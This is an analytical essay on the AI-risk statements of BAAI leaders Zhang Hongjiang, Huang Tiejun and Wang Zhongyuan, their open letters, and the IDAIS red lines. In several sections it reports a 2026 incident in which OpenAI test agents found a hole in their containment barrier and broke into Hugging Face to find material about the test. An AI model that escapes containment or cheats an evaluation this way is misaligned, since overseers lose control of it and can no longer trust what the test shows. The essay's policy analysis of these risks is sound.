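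Knight does not quote Zhang explaining that last remark. He may have thought that a more capable model would misunderstand its instructions less often, or that AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems, as Altman had suggested in his talk. By March 2024, however, Zhang was presenting growing capability as the source of the danger. He may have believed both, since a capable model can be safer in ordinary use but more dangerous if it ever pursues the wrong goal. But the published *WIRED* interview does not mention extinction, so it would be wrong to treat it as an early version of his 2024 warning.

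### Nuclear power and the price of safety

Around the end of March 2024, Zhang repeated the extinction warning to a Chinese audience at a panel in Beijing with the policy scholar Xue Lan and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang. *The Intellectual* (知识分子), a non-profit that runs a science account on WeChat, held the panel. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), by an anonymous ChinaTalk contributor, provides a full translation. The translation is machine-assisted and was checked only for obvious errors, but it follows the speakers' own words, so it is closer to what Zhang said than either record of the forum speech.

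Zhang told the audience he had heard at a closed-door AI meeting that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear power equipment goes to safety. The figure surprised him, but he believed it. He asked whether AI developers shouldn't then spend 10% or 15%, "because this technology may also lead to human extinction?" He also wanted every model to pass a safety certification before release.

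Zhang named no source for the 95%, so it is better to treat it as an illustration than as a fact about the nuclear industry. His request is modest. A reactor accident can ruin a region, so if AI could end humanity, the comparison would seem to justify spending far more than 15%. He probably chose a number that a company might accept.

On the same panel he defended scaling more bluntly than he had at the forum. He said that people who expected scaling to reach its limits soon were "not real practitioners", and he explicitly disagreed with LeCun, who doubts that systems trained only on data can reach AGI. He found it reasonable that Altman might want to raise 7 trillion dollars for chips. These remarks alone would make him sound like an enthusiast, and he did believe that AGI was coming.

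Zhang spoke to the Financial Times in June 2024 for *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI* (2024). The headline quotes him as saying that "AI systems should never be able to deceive humans". The introduction describes him as one of China's leading advocates of AI safeguards and says he considers international collaboration key. One of the red lines he had signed that March also concerned deception.

Zhang's rule addresses part of what his forum speech left out. If a system with bad aims cannot hide them, people may discover them in testing and stop it. But "never be able to" is a hard standard to meet, because a model trained to be honest in nearly all the cases its developers try may still be able to lie. A system that understands people well enough to explain things to them probably knows enough to mislead them. A developer could more realistically show that a model does not deceive people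 in many different tests, though this is a weaker assurance than Zhang wants.

### Fewer warnings in 2025, a sharper one in 2026

Zhang returned to the China Development Forum on 24 March 2025. According to the foundation's Chinese summary of the session, he discussed the cheap models of the Chinese company DeepSeek and the move from chatbots to *agents*, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. He expected AI to affect 60% of white-collar jobs worldwide and thought it might put half of all jobs at risk of replacement by 2045. The summary does not mention extinction or loss of control. He shared the session, which was about inclusive development, with three other speakers, so the omission may reflect the topic or the summary writers' choices.

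On 10 September that year, he discussed the risks of AGI with scholars and industry representatives at Fudan University in Shanghai. The conversation also covered how to control models in the face of existential risk (Li, 2025, *Dr. Zhang Hongjiang Visits the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance*). The next day he addressed the Bund Summit, a large technology conference in the city. He said the scaling law still held, described an economy of interacting agents and cited more than $300 billion of expected American spending on AI that year. The warning about AI in *2025外滩大会* ("2025 Bund Summit"), a news report by a different Li (2025), comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, not Zhang.

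At the 2026 Bund Summit, Zhang spoke of AI becoming a "partner" and of people's need to recover their own agency. Sina Finance's *张宏江表示AI让人类从被替代到被放大* (2026) reported this broadly hopeful message under a headline about AI "amplifying" people instead of replacing them. Zhang was far more worried two weeks later in Yicai's *专访张宏江* (2026) ("Interview with Zhang Hongjiang"), which is based on a conversation in Singapore on 24 September. In July an OpenAI agent had broken out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhang feared that AI had now crossed some of the red lines of 2024. The subheading above that passage states as fact that AI has crossed them.

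Zhang was more concerned that nobody had designed the agent to do harm than about the damage itself. He divided the dangers of large models into misuse by bad people, models built with malicious intent, and models built without malice that cause unexpected harm while carrying out a task. The last frightened him most, because such a model can plan its own behaviour without recognising the risk in it.

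This is a better argument than the one about learning curves. A capable agent with an ordinary task may find that the quickest way to finish it is to break into somebody else's computers. The argument doesn't depend on the agent being conscious, as Huang and his co-authors' argument did in 2021, or on it hating people. In the break-in, people did lose control of a system for a time. That is still far from an agent that nobody can ever stop, and Zhang did not claim otherwise. He said frontier models were not yet that "crazy", and that researchers worried about the future because abilities were rising so quickly.

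He also said that agents would bring greater risk as they gained long memory and, in the Chinese text, "self-purification" (自我净化). The phrase is almost certainly a slip for "self-evolution" (自我进化), which sounds nearly the same and would fit his earlier fear of systems that improve themselves. His emphasis had changed when he discussed open models. In 2024 he strongly supported open source and said it made models easier to check. By 2026 he was warning that people can easily retrain models whose weights are public, so these models carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones.

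Zhang returned to the nuclear comparison in more detail. He recalled that a professor from the University of California, Berkeley, had asked at the Ditchley Park meeting in 2023 what share of research money for nuclear power stations went on safety. That was probably the closed-door meeting he had mentioned in 2024, and the professor was probably Stuart Russell. He added that AI would be harder to police. Nuclear tests are carried out mostly by states, and satellites and seismometers can detect them, whereas many competing companies develop AI, and software is hard to track.

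For that reason he did not expect individual countries or companies to restrain themselves. He wanted international coordination and monitoring, and said national interests should give way when human survival is at risk. In the English version, Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), he asks for more effort to test "the reliability and security of models". "Security" translates *anquan*, which can also mean "safety", and the break-in and the nuclear comparison suggest he was talking largely about safety.

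### An investor's interest

Zhang joined Source Code Capital in 2017 and was still an investment partner there in September 2026. The firm has backed ByteDance, Meituan and the carmaker Li Auto, according to Bit Wise. All three could gain from cheaper and better AI, though Zhang may not personally have a stake in them.

Zhang invests in technology companies, which gives readers a reason to be careful with his optimism. In the 2026 interview he denied that spending on AI infrastructure was a bubble and argued that data centres took no larger a share of the economy than railways had in the nineteenth century. Investors benefit when others believe this. His demands for safety spending and certification conflict with that interest, since these measures would cost AI companies money and delay their products.

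Zhang's investments probably explain his confidence in scaling more than his fear of extinction. Certification could favour large companies, which can afford it more easily than their smaller rivals, and warnings about an all-powerful technology could also advertise it. But investors who want publicity have easier ways to get it than asking developers to put 15% of their research budgets into safety. His choice of title doesn't show whether his investments influence his warnings, since the Fudan centre introduced him as an investor when he came to discuss the risks of AGI.

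### Are the warnings meant for foreigners?

Logogram considers it unlikely that Chinese warnings about AI are, as some readers suspect, a performance for foreigners, meant to make China look responsible or to encourage others to slow down. Most of the statements in the Logogram essay are in Chinese and appeared on local platforms, and many come from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, so they would mainly have affected opinion inside China. But the essay covers Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, and Zhang Hongjiang's record is more mixed.

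| Date | Occasion | Main audience | Strongest reported concern | Fits the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | *WIRED* interview | Foreign | Concern about new capabilities | No |
| March 2024 | China Development Forum | Chinese and foreign | Human extinction | Partly |
| Spring 2024 | *The Intellectual* panel | Chinese | Human extinction | Yes |
| June 2024 | *Financial Times* interview | Foreign | Deception by AI | No |
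| September 2025 | Fudan roundtable | Chinese | Risks of AGI | Yes, but with little detail |
| September 2026 | Yicai interview | Chinese, with an English version | Risk to human survival | Mostly |

The panel is the clearest case where Zhang was unlikely to be performing for foreigners. He spoke in Chinese and took questions from people at a Chinese AI company and a Chinese research academy. His remarks reached English readers only because an outsider translated the event six weeks later. He was also telling an audience in Beijing about an idea he had probably picked up from a foreign scientist in England.

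It is harder to tell which audience the forum speech was meant for. The foundation's background note describes the event as a way both to signal China's openness to the world and to serve the central leadership's decision-making. Zhang's plea for international cooperation suited the first purpose. But a senior government researcher chaired his session, and the organisers published the extinction warning in Chinese, which suggests that the speech was also meant for a domestic audience.

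Speaking to a Chinese audience does not prove that Zhang was sincere. Logogram finds it plausible that some experts talk about safety to join a supposed global class of farsighted technologists, especially when their interest is recent and shallow. Zhang's argument in 2024 was undeveloped, but he kept returning to the subject for more than two years, and in 2026 he explained his worries more specifically.

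Zhang spoke at the 2025 forum in the same session as the global heads of KPMG and Bain. That would have been a natural place to repeat his warnings if he had meant them for foreigners, but in the published summary he talked about DeepSeek and jobs.

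## Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan in speeches and interviews since 2023

Huang Tiejun spoke at BAAI's conference in June 2023 about how hard it would be for people to control something more intelligent than themselves, at the same forum and on the same day that Zhang Hongjiang questioned Sam Altman. He argued that researchers know too little about building safe AI for anyone to end the discussion, according to *AI Safety in China #1*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that co-hosted the forum. Huang was BAAI's director then and has kept returning to the subject as its chairman. Wang Zhongyuan, the director since February 2024, mostly talks about other things.

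Many of Huang's remarks from 2023 to 2025 have reached English readers through Logogram, which translates short phrases from longer Chinese talks and interviews, often without what came before them.

### Speed, bombs and fertiliser

Huang said he finds AI "scary" because it can learn almost anything and works thousands of times faster than people, Logogram reports. In 2023 he said machines had already surpassed people in some narrow ways, since they could use sensors more precise than human sense organs and large language models had more general knowledge than any one person.

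Speed makes supervision difficult. If a machine works 1,000 times faster than a person, it does in one hour what would take a person about 25 working weeks. A supervisor cannot check all of that in an hour and has to rely on samples or on other machines. But Huang's remark, like Zhang's learning curves, doesn't explain why a machine would have bad aims.

Huang also separates risks that arrive suddenly from risks that build up. The first atomic bomb alarmed people at once, while chemical fertiliser caused pollution gradually and the harm was hard to measure. Logogram reports that he puts the flood of poor machine-written text in the second group.

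This explains well why people neglect slow harms, but it is less helpful for loss of control. Governments and scientists survived the bomb and could learn from it, but nobody would be left to learn from a catastrophe that ended humanity. Loss of control could also come slowly, if people hand decisions to machines one at a time and each handover seems sensible. The worst outcome would then resemble a slow harm, like that of fertiliser, until very late.

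### AGI in the 2040s

Huang's AGI forecast has barely moved in a decade, though such forecasts often slip later as the years pass. In 2015 he expected AGI around 2045, and in 2024 he said it would take 20 years. ChatGPT does not seem to have changed his forecast. After the 2024 forecast, he asked, "what will be left for us to do?", which is a worry about people's purpose more than their survival.

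Huang expects some important abilities much sooner. In June 2026 he told reporters that robots might match people at everyday physical work within two or three years, according to 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) ("70-minute in-depth conversation with Huang Tiejun"). He meant that they would have the common sense of an ordinary worker, not a scientist. He thought a machine that fully understood the world, from atoms and proteins to dealings between people, would take far longer, which may be why 2045 still seems reasonable to him.

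### The spear and the shield

In mid-2025, an interviewer asked Huang whether improving AI's capabilities and improving its safety were contradictory aims. The Chinese word for "contradiction", *maodun* (矛盾), literally means "spear-shield" and comes from an old story about a man who sells a spear that can pierce anything and a shield that nothing can pierce. Huang used the same image in his answer, saying that one shouldn't blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields.

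Logogram describes this as an apparent "def/acc" (defensive accelerationism) position, whose supporters want to speed up protective technology instead of slowing down technology in general. There are good reasons to hold this view. The "spear" also has useful applications, such as finding new medicines, and a country that holds back its own may only fall behind. Better AI can also improve the shields. At its 2026 conference, BAAI released an agent that identifies harmful proteins, according to 智东西's opening-day report, *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界* (2026). Such a tool could help stop someone from making a biological weapon.

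But a stronger shield is enough only if it improves as fast as the spear. Suppose attackers' abilities double every year while defenders' grow by half. After five years the attackers are 32 times as capable as they were and the defenders about 7.6 times, so the attackers' advantage has more than quadrupled and the defenders are less safe despite improving every year. Slowing the attackers would help for the same reason as speeding up the defenders, and Huang's image gives no reason to rule it out. To do that he needs a further argument, for example that nobody can enforce a slowdown. His 2018 view that nobody can halt the evolution of intelligence might have supplied one.

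The image of a spear and shield fits misuse better than loss of control. A shield protects other people from the spear's owner. An AI system that resists its operators chooses its own targets, which may include its owners, and it can study the defenses against it.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a small example. Zhong Yan (2026) explains it in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), written for the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. OpenAI's researchers had relaxed the safety limits on AI agents to test the agents' ability to attack computer systems, but still barred them from direct internet access. The agents found a flaw in the barrier, worked out that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke in to look for it. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the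 teacher's drawers for the answers.

The agents found a hole in the barrier OpenAI was using to contain them. Developers can build stronger barriers, but when the threat comes from inside, every gain in the system's skill also makes the existing barriers less effective. Attack and defense therefore no longer improve independently, unlike the spear and shield in Huang's comparison.

### Did the pause letter delay GPT-5?

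Huang signed the March 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause work on more powerful models for six months. In the 2025 interview, he gave no sign that he regretted signing, and he claimed that the letter was why OpenAI had still not released GPT-5.

The release dates do not support his claim. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61*, and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the date on OpenAI's Chinese launch announcement, *GPT‑5 登場* (2025). GPT-5 came almost 29 months after GPT-4, a slightly shorter gap than the one of about 33 months between GPT-3, released in mid-2020, and GPT-4.

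Some evidence supports Huang's view. *GPT-5 not in training yet*, a student essay by Salokangas, reports that Altman said in 2023 that GPT-5 was not yet in training and would not be "for some time". OpenAI may have been heeding the letter, or it may have just finished GPT-4 and been deciding what to build next.

Altman later gave other reasons. In 2024 he told Reddit users that OpenAI was short of computing power and was putting its reasoning models first, according to Futunn's *When will GPT-5 be released?*, an item on an investors' news feed. In an April 2025 post, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he announced that two more reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, would come out before GPT-5. Logogram adds that OpenAI probably worried that a modest update called "GPT-5" would disappoint people.

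OpenAI's models kept improving throughout, and the Center for AI Safety did not consider GPT-5 a step change from the company's other recent models. At most, then, the letter delayed the use of the name GPT-5. Huang's claim is better evidence of his attitude to the letter than of its effect. He would be unlikely to credit it with holding back the world's best-known AI company if he were embarrassed to have signed it.

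### Equal effort on risk

On another occasion Huang called for as much investment in responding to AI's risks as in developing it, though he doubted this was realistic. His target is far higher than the 10% or 15% of research spending that Zhang suggested in 2024. It also partly answers the objection about growth rates, because safety work would at least receive as much effort as AI development.

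Even with half the money, safety research could fall behind capability research if safety is the harder problem. Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed a standard based on results. Under his "AI-45° Law", safety and capability should advance at the same rate, following a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. This standard is harder to apply than an equal split of funding because there is no agreed unit for safety, but it would reveal whether safety was falling behind despite equal funding.

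If Huang expects spending on defences against AI to stay too low, then by his own account those defences will probably be too weak. That would give him a reason to want slower development, at least as a second choice. In 2023 he signed a letter that asked for slower development, but in 2025 he argued for building defences faster instead. The translated passages don't show how he reconciles the two positions.

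### AGI as guardian of civilisation

Huang's hopes for AGI are as large as his fears. He has said its "core mission" is to be the "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation. In this vision, according to Logogram, AGI would help people deal with climate change and go beyond the limits of the human body, and would expand into space while people "watch over" the Earth.

The division of labour makes sense. Human bodies need air, water and protection from radiation, and a trip to another star would take many lifetimes. Machines could make the trip with far less support and carry human knowledge. In 2015 Huang hoped that humanity would merge into the evolution of a "superbrain". In the later version people keep their own place and task, which makes it easier to see what they would gain.

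At the BAAI conference in June 2026, Huang responded to a backdrop reading "100 kinds of relationship between humans and AI" by saying that humans are the parents and AI is the child, the *Economic Observer* reported. Parents can be proud of a child who surpasses them, but they also expect to lose control of the child eventually and rely on how they raised it. AI developers do not yet know how to instil values as reliably as most parents do, so the comparison is reassuring only if that problem is solved.

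Logogram suggests that Huang may put the chance of AI turning out wonderfully, his "p(utopia)", higher than the chance of it turning out disastrously, his "p(doom)". That would explain why he wants to go ahead. But great hopes can also be a reason for patience. If AGI could protect civilisation for thousands of years, waiting a decade to make it safer would be a small loss by comparison, provided the wait did make it safer.

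### "Feasible but not controllable"

Huang's June 2026 conversation with reporters, published in edited form by 智东西, is the fullest recent record of his views in Chinese. Asked how robots would deal with situations that nobody could predict, he said BAAI would never leave machines to act on their own and that their behaviour had to stay within a framework of rules. He said people could monitor what a machine perceived and intended, and step in at any update, as one might stop a person who is about to act. He also said that machines would not develop deep ideas such as attacking on their own initiative, but that they still needed safeguards because they lack human reason and a sense of the law.

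This answer is much more confident than the 2021 paper he co-wrote, which treated unexplained models and misleading good behaviour as central dangers. Engineers can record a robot's sensor data and stop its arm, but it is much harder to tell why a large neural network has chosen a plan, and Huang did not explain what had made its intentions "completely transparent" (完全透明). About a month later, the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, following a plan they had formed themselves. They were software agents, not robots, so the attack does not directly refute his answer. But Zhong draws a lesson from it that applies to robots as well: an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a route its designers never imagined. A supervisor who approves each step may therefore miss the overall plan.

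Huang was less reassuring about AI systems that improve themselves, calling self-evolution "feasible but not controllable" (可行但不可控), according to the summary at the top of the article, which does not include his reasoning. In 2021 he and his co-authors had asked humanity to design a controlled intelligence explosion, a plan that fails if self-evolution cannot be controlled.

He did not conclude that anyone should stop, and according to the same summary, he warned against exaggerating the danger. He said that AI and people might coexist rationally because AI needs electricity and people need food. But these needs can conflict, because power stations and farms both use land and water. A machine that keeps acquiring more electricity could leave less of both for people. Zhong's article retells Nick Bostrom's story of such a conflict, in which a machine makes paperclips until it has used up the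 Earth.

Huang also said that AI had begun to behave as if it were conscious, though consciousness in the narrow human sense had not appeared. Uncontrollable consciousness was a main part of his case for catastrophe in 2021, but he sounded calmer by 2026, when he thought he could see early signs of consciousness.

### Wang Zhongyuan's subject is the physical world

Wang's best-known theme is that AI is moving from "predicting the next word" to "predicting the next state" of the world. A language model guesses the next word, while a *world model* would predict what happens next in a physical scene, such as a cup falling if a robot pushes it. Wang presented this idea with BAAI's yearly list of AI trends in January 2026. 环球网's *智源研究院发布2026十大AI技术趋势* (2026) reported the launch with both safety and "super applications" in the headline. He made the idea his main message at the June conference, according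 to 贾's *智源研究院院长王仲远：AI正从“预测Token”迈向“预测状态”* (2026) in the *China Youth Daily*.

*“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (每日经济新闻, 2026) describes self-evolving AI as one of the most discussed topics at that conference. It quotes several guests on the subject, but quotes Wang on world models and on how the conference's leading topics had changed since 2023. The *China Securities Journal* reported that Wang also presented an agent that reads heart scans, which he said could bring expert diagnosis to small local hospitals. 智东西 reported that one guest, the American cryptographer Whitfield Diffie, predicted that machine intelligence would surpass people and run the world by 2050.

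Wang explained his views at more length in a *Beijing News* interview that Sina republished on 30 November 2026. In 2023, while still a vice-president at an internet company, he taught an AI lesson at a primary school. A girl asked him what children still needed to learn if AI could do everything. He said the question struck him deeply and helped persuade him to return to research. He wanted to advance the technology and make sure it did good.

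Wang used to think AGI was 40 or 50 years away. ChatGPT made him think it might take only four or five, and he now believes that AI may already have reached a form of AGI in the digital world, judging by its work in programming, mathematics and science. He expects AGI in the physical world to take much longer. He and Huang may disagree less about timing than it seems, since Huang's forecast is for machines that perceive the world as people do and can do everything people can.

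Wang's stated worries are mostly about robots, such as whether one bringing an old person a cup of water will spill it or serve it scalding. He said that harm in the physical world may be impossible to undo, while people can sometimes repair harm in the digital world. According to the interviewer, he also warned of "uncontrollable factors" (不可控因素) if robots enter factories and homes without being able to predict what their actions will do. He was talking about unreliable machines, though in English the phrase can sound like a fear of losing control of AI. He announced that BAAI would hold an open day in December 2026 and planned to publish test data and standards for the safety of physical AI.

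Wang said AI brings great uncertainty, and he asked whether his generation would leave behind a better world or a more uncertain one. He did not mention extinction or loss of control over advanced AI.

### What their silences can show

Silence is evidence that someone is unconcerned only if a worried person would probably have spoken in the same situation. A model launch speech is a poor test, because most directors would talk about the models. The November interview is a better test. After Wang described the dangers of robots, the reporter remarked that he was now talking about ethics and safety, and asked whether this was his own judgement or BAAI's responsibility. Wang could easily have brought up loss of control, but he talked about BAAI's mission and its tests for physical AI.

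That suggests extreme risk is not the first thing he thinks about when he speaks for BAAI, but it does not show that he dismisses it. He signed the Beijing statement of March 2024, and his institute is now focusing on physical AI. Most of the evidence is from 2026, so it cannot establish that he avoided the subject at the 2024 and 2025 conferences.

Neither Huang nor Wang seems to have commented publicly on the break-ins of summer 2026 or the calls to slow AI development that followed, though a remark in a lecture or small publication could easily have been missed. Huang gave his long interview before the break-ins, but Wang gave his more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Wang discussed OpenAI's newest model but not the company's runaway agents.

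Censorship probably doesn't explain the silence about the break-ins themselves. Zhong discussed them on a leading Party website within days of OpenAI's disclosure and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI gets completely out of control. On 1 October the science ministry's newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*, asked in a headline whether AI development needed to slow down.

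Supporting a slowdown would have been more awkward. Zhong insists that refusing to develop AI is never the answer to these risks, and blames the break-in partly on America's market-led approach. In September Zheng Youde wrote in a commentary for Yicai that a few incidents under test conditions could not justify suspending all research. He also suspected that American companies might be using talk of safety to strengthen their position, since they kept building more capable models while warning about them. Logogram notes that prominent Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines in public, but have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. Huang and Wang's silence about a slowdown is therefore weaker evidence of their beliefs than their silence about the break-ins, which they could have discussed safely. Zhang Hongjiang did so at length in September.

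## Open letters and joint statements signed by BAAI leaders

Huang, Zhang and Wang have also signed warnings that other people helped write. Huang signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. All three signed a statement in Beijing in March 2024 that proposed five "red lines", things no AI system should do or be able to do. Zhang signed two more such statements and Wang signed one.

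Those statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. The table also includes texts that no BAAI leader seems to have signed, and the signatures of three scientists who have held BAAI posts while working mainly elsewhere.

| Date | Text | BAAI leaders who signed, and their posts | Affiliated scientists who signed |
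|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | BAAI issued them as an institution | No personal signatures |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Huang, director | Zeng Yi |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction | Probably none | Zeng Yi |
| October 2023 | IDAIS Oxford | Zhang, adviser and former chairman | Zeng Yi |
| March 2024 | IDAIS Beijing | Huang, chairman; Wang, director; Zhang, chair of the Academic Advisory Committee | Zeng Yi, Yang Yaodong |
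| September 2024 | IDAIS Venice | Wang, director; Zhang, founding chairman | Zeng Yi, Yang Yaodong, Tang Jie |
| July 2025 | IDAIS Shanghai | None | None |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | None confirmed | Tang Jie; Zeng Yi supplied a supporting quotation |
| Autumn 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| April 2026 | IDAIS London | None confirmed | None confirmed |

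The names for the first four dialogues come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. FAR.AI, a research organisation whose head also signed, lists the same BAAI names for the first three on its page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The two lists differ on whether one Berkeley scientist signed in Venice, so at least one is wrong.

IDAIS also updates people's titles after the event. Its list for March 2024 describes Geoffrey Hinton as a Nobel laureate, but he didn't win the prize until that October. Its list for the Oxford meeting calls Zhang "Founding Chairman", but Tsinghua AIR called him an adviser at the time. IDAIS lists Zeng, Yang and Tang by their university, company or Academy of Sciences titles, never by a BAAI title.

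### The Beijing AI Principles of 2019

BAAI published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019, six months after it opened. Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance joined BAAI in issuing them. The 15 short principles cover the research, use and governance of AI. Zhang and Huang led BAAI at the time, but neither signed the principles personally.

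The last principle, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and calls for "strategic designs" to ensure that AI always benefits society and nature. Under other principles, developers should make AI systems more controllable, and institutions should cooperate to avoid a "malicious AI race".

Someone who thinks the danger from AGI is tiny could accept all of this, because research on a possible risk may show that the risk is small. The principles set no limit on what anyone may build, and they do not mention extinction. They are interesting mainly for their date, because a new, city-funded institute put superintelligence on its official agenda two years before Huang and his co-authors wrote about catastrophe.

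### Huang and the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023. Signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers, and governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

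Huang almost certainly signed the letter. Anyone could add a name on the website, and the total reached 31,810. Pranksters added false names in the first days, including Xi Jinping's, so a signer's own later remarks are better evidence than an entry on the list. Logogram reports that Huang signed and that he discussed the letter in 2025 without disowning it. Zhang also told *WIRED* in June 2023 that BAAI's director, the post Huang held, was among the signatories. A *South China Morning Post* report on Chinese signatories, reprinted in Communications Today's *International Circuit*, does not mention Huang, but it covers only a handful of people.

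Signing the letter commits a person to a policy more clearly than to a forecast. The letter states that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", but it presents its more frightening ideas as questions, such as whether people should develop minds that might replace them, or "risk loss of control of our civilization". A signer can answer "no" to both questions without a view on how likely these outcomes are.

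Signing also meant little sacrifice for BAAI. The institute had no model close to GPT-4, so the pause would have stopped OpenAI and perhaps a few other companies while everyone else caught up. That advantage for a Chinese developer may be part of the reason for signing, but it isn't needed to explain it, because Huang had already put his name to a warning about self-improving machines in 2021, when there was no prospect of an American pause.

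Other Chinese signatories had different opinions of the letter. According to Shen (2023), Zeng Yi told the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* that six months would not be long enough to think through the risks and prevent them. He thought the challenge from AI might be more urgent than climate change. Zhang Yizhe, of Nanjing University of Science and Technology, signed because he hoped for better coordination between large companies, but told the *South China Morning Post* he did not agree with everything in the letter. Huang's signature alone therefore doesn't show whether he found the letter too weak, too strong or about right.

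### The sentence about extinction

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to let experts see how many others shared that concern.

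Zeng signed, as did Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Zhang Hongjiang, Huang and Wang are not among the several hundred leading signatories on the Center's page. They most likely did not sign, since the page would probably have listed the chairman or director of a major Chinese institute. It is unknown whether anyone asked them to sign.

Huang signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement. Sam Altman did the opposite, and criticised the letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). A person could think that AI might kill everyone but that a six-month pause is a bad remedy, or could want a pause only because of unemployment, propaganda or a dangerous race between companies. So Huang's signature on the pause letter does not show that he agreed with the extinction statement.

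### Oxford and a third of the research budget

The first IDAIS meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended. Tsinghua AIR reported that some of them signed the statement, so signing was optional for Zhang Hongjiang.

By signing, he agreed that AI may pose an existential risk within decades and that future systems might escape human control. He also supported clear red lines and mandatory registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. Operators would have to shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy. This would be hard to do with open models, such as those BAAI releases, because nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once people have downloaded them.

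The signatories called on leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development funds on safety, according to the text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. They also asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

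A one-third minimum would let a developer spend at most two yuan on other AI research for each yuan spent on safety. Suppose a company has a research budget of 1 billion yuan and spends 5% of it, or 50 million, on safety. To reach one third without cutting other research, it would have to raise safety spending to 475 million, almost ten times as much, which would increase its total budget by more than 40%. Few companies would do that voluntarily while their competitors did not.

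The one-third rule would also be easy to game. The signatories wanted systems to follow their designers' intent, resist misuse and stay under human control. Training a chatbot to follow instructions serves the first aim but also makes a better product. A company could therefore reach one third by relabeling much of its ordinary work as safety research, without making anyone safer. To detect this, an auditor would need to know which projects the company would have paid for anyway.

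Zhang also signed the Beijing statement of March 2024, which repeated the call for at least one third. About three weeks later, speaking for himself at the panel in Beijing, he suggested 10% or 15%. He may have signed the higher figure because others in the group wanted it, or asked the audience for a lower one because it sounded achievable. Either way, a number in a joint statement is a poor guide to what one signatory would ask for on his own. Huang has moved higher, since his call for equal investment in risk and development implies a half.

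The request to governments also suited BAAI, a non-profit funded largely by public money. That is no reason to think Zhang was insincere, but this part of the proposal would have required no sacrifice from him.

### The Beijing red lines

IDAIS's March 2024 *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* matters most for BAAI because the academy's chairman, director and founding chairman all signed it. It says that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks" within the signatories' lifetimes. It proposes the red lines as a way for countries to coordinate and describes the list as non-exhaustive.

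*Autonomous replication or improvement.* An AI system should not "be able to" copy or upgrade itself, or build a new system of similar or greater ability, unless people explicitly approve and help. The words "be able to" make the rule strict, because a system with the ability would cross the line even if it never used it. They also make the rule hard to apply, because the ability depends partly on the system's surroundings. A model locked in a secure data centre cannot copy its own weights, but the same model with the right passwords might. The line does not forbid self-improvement that people approve and take part in, so Huang could sign it without giving up the "controlled intelligence explosion" that he and his co-authors had called for in 2021.

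*Power-seeking.* Under the statement, no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". This restricts a system's actions but not its capabilities, and its scope depends on the meaning of "unduly". If an agent that runs a company's website rents another server during a busy week, it gains resources, but its owner would welcome that. If it collects passwords it does not need for its work, it has probably crossed the line. Many cases will fall in between, and the statement does not specify who should judge them.

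*Help with weapons.* No system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Testers can estimate this increase by comparing how well one group does on related tasks with an AI system and how well another does with only the internet. The signatories did not define "substantially". Two years later, participants at the London meeting wrote that AI systems already provided "substantial virology uplift" when people drew up laboratory protocols, compared with internet access alone. The similar wording suggests that AI systems were no longer far from this line, though a protocol is still a long way from a weapon.

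One red line is that no AI system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. An AI that finds a software flaw and reports it does not cross this line. But finding a flaw takes much the same skill as exploiting it, so a developer who wants a model to defend computers may have trouble keeping it from crossing the line. In 2026 Zhang feared that AI had already crossed some of the red lines.

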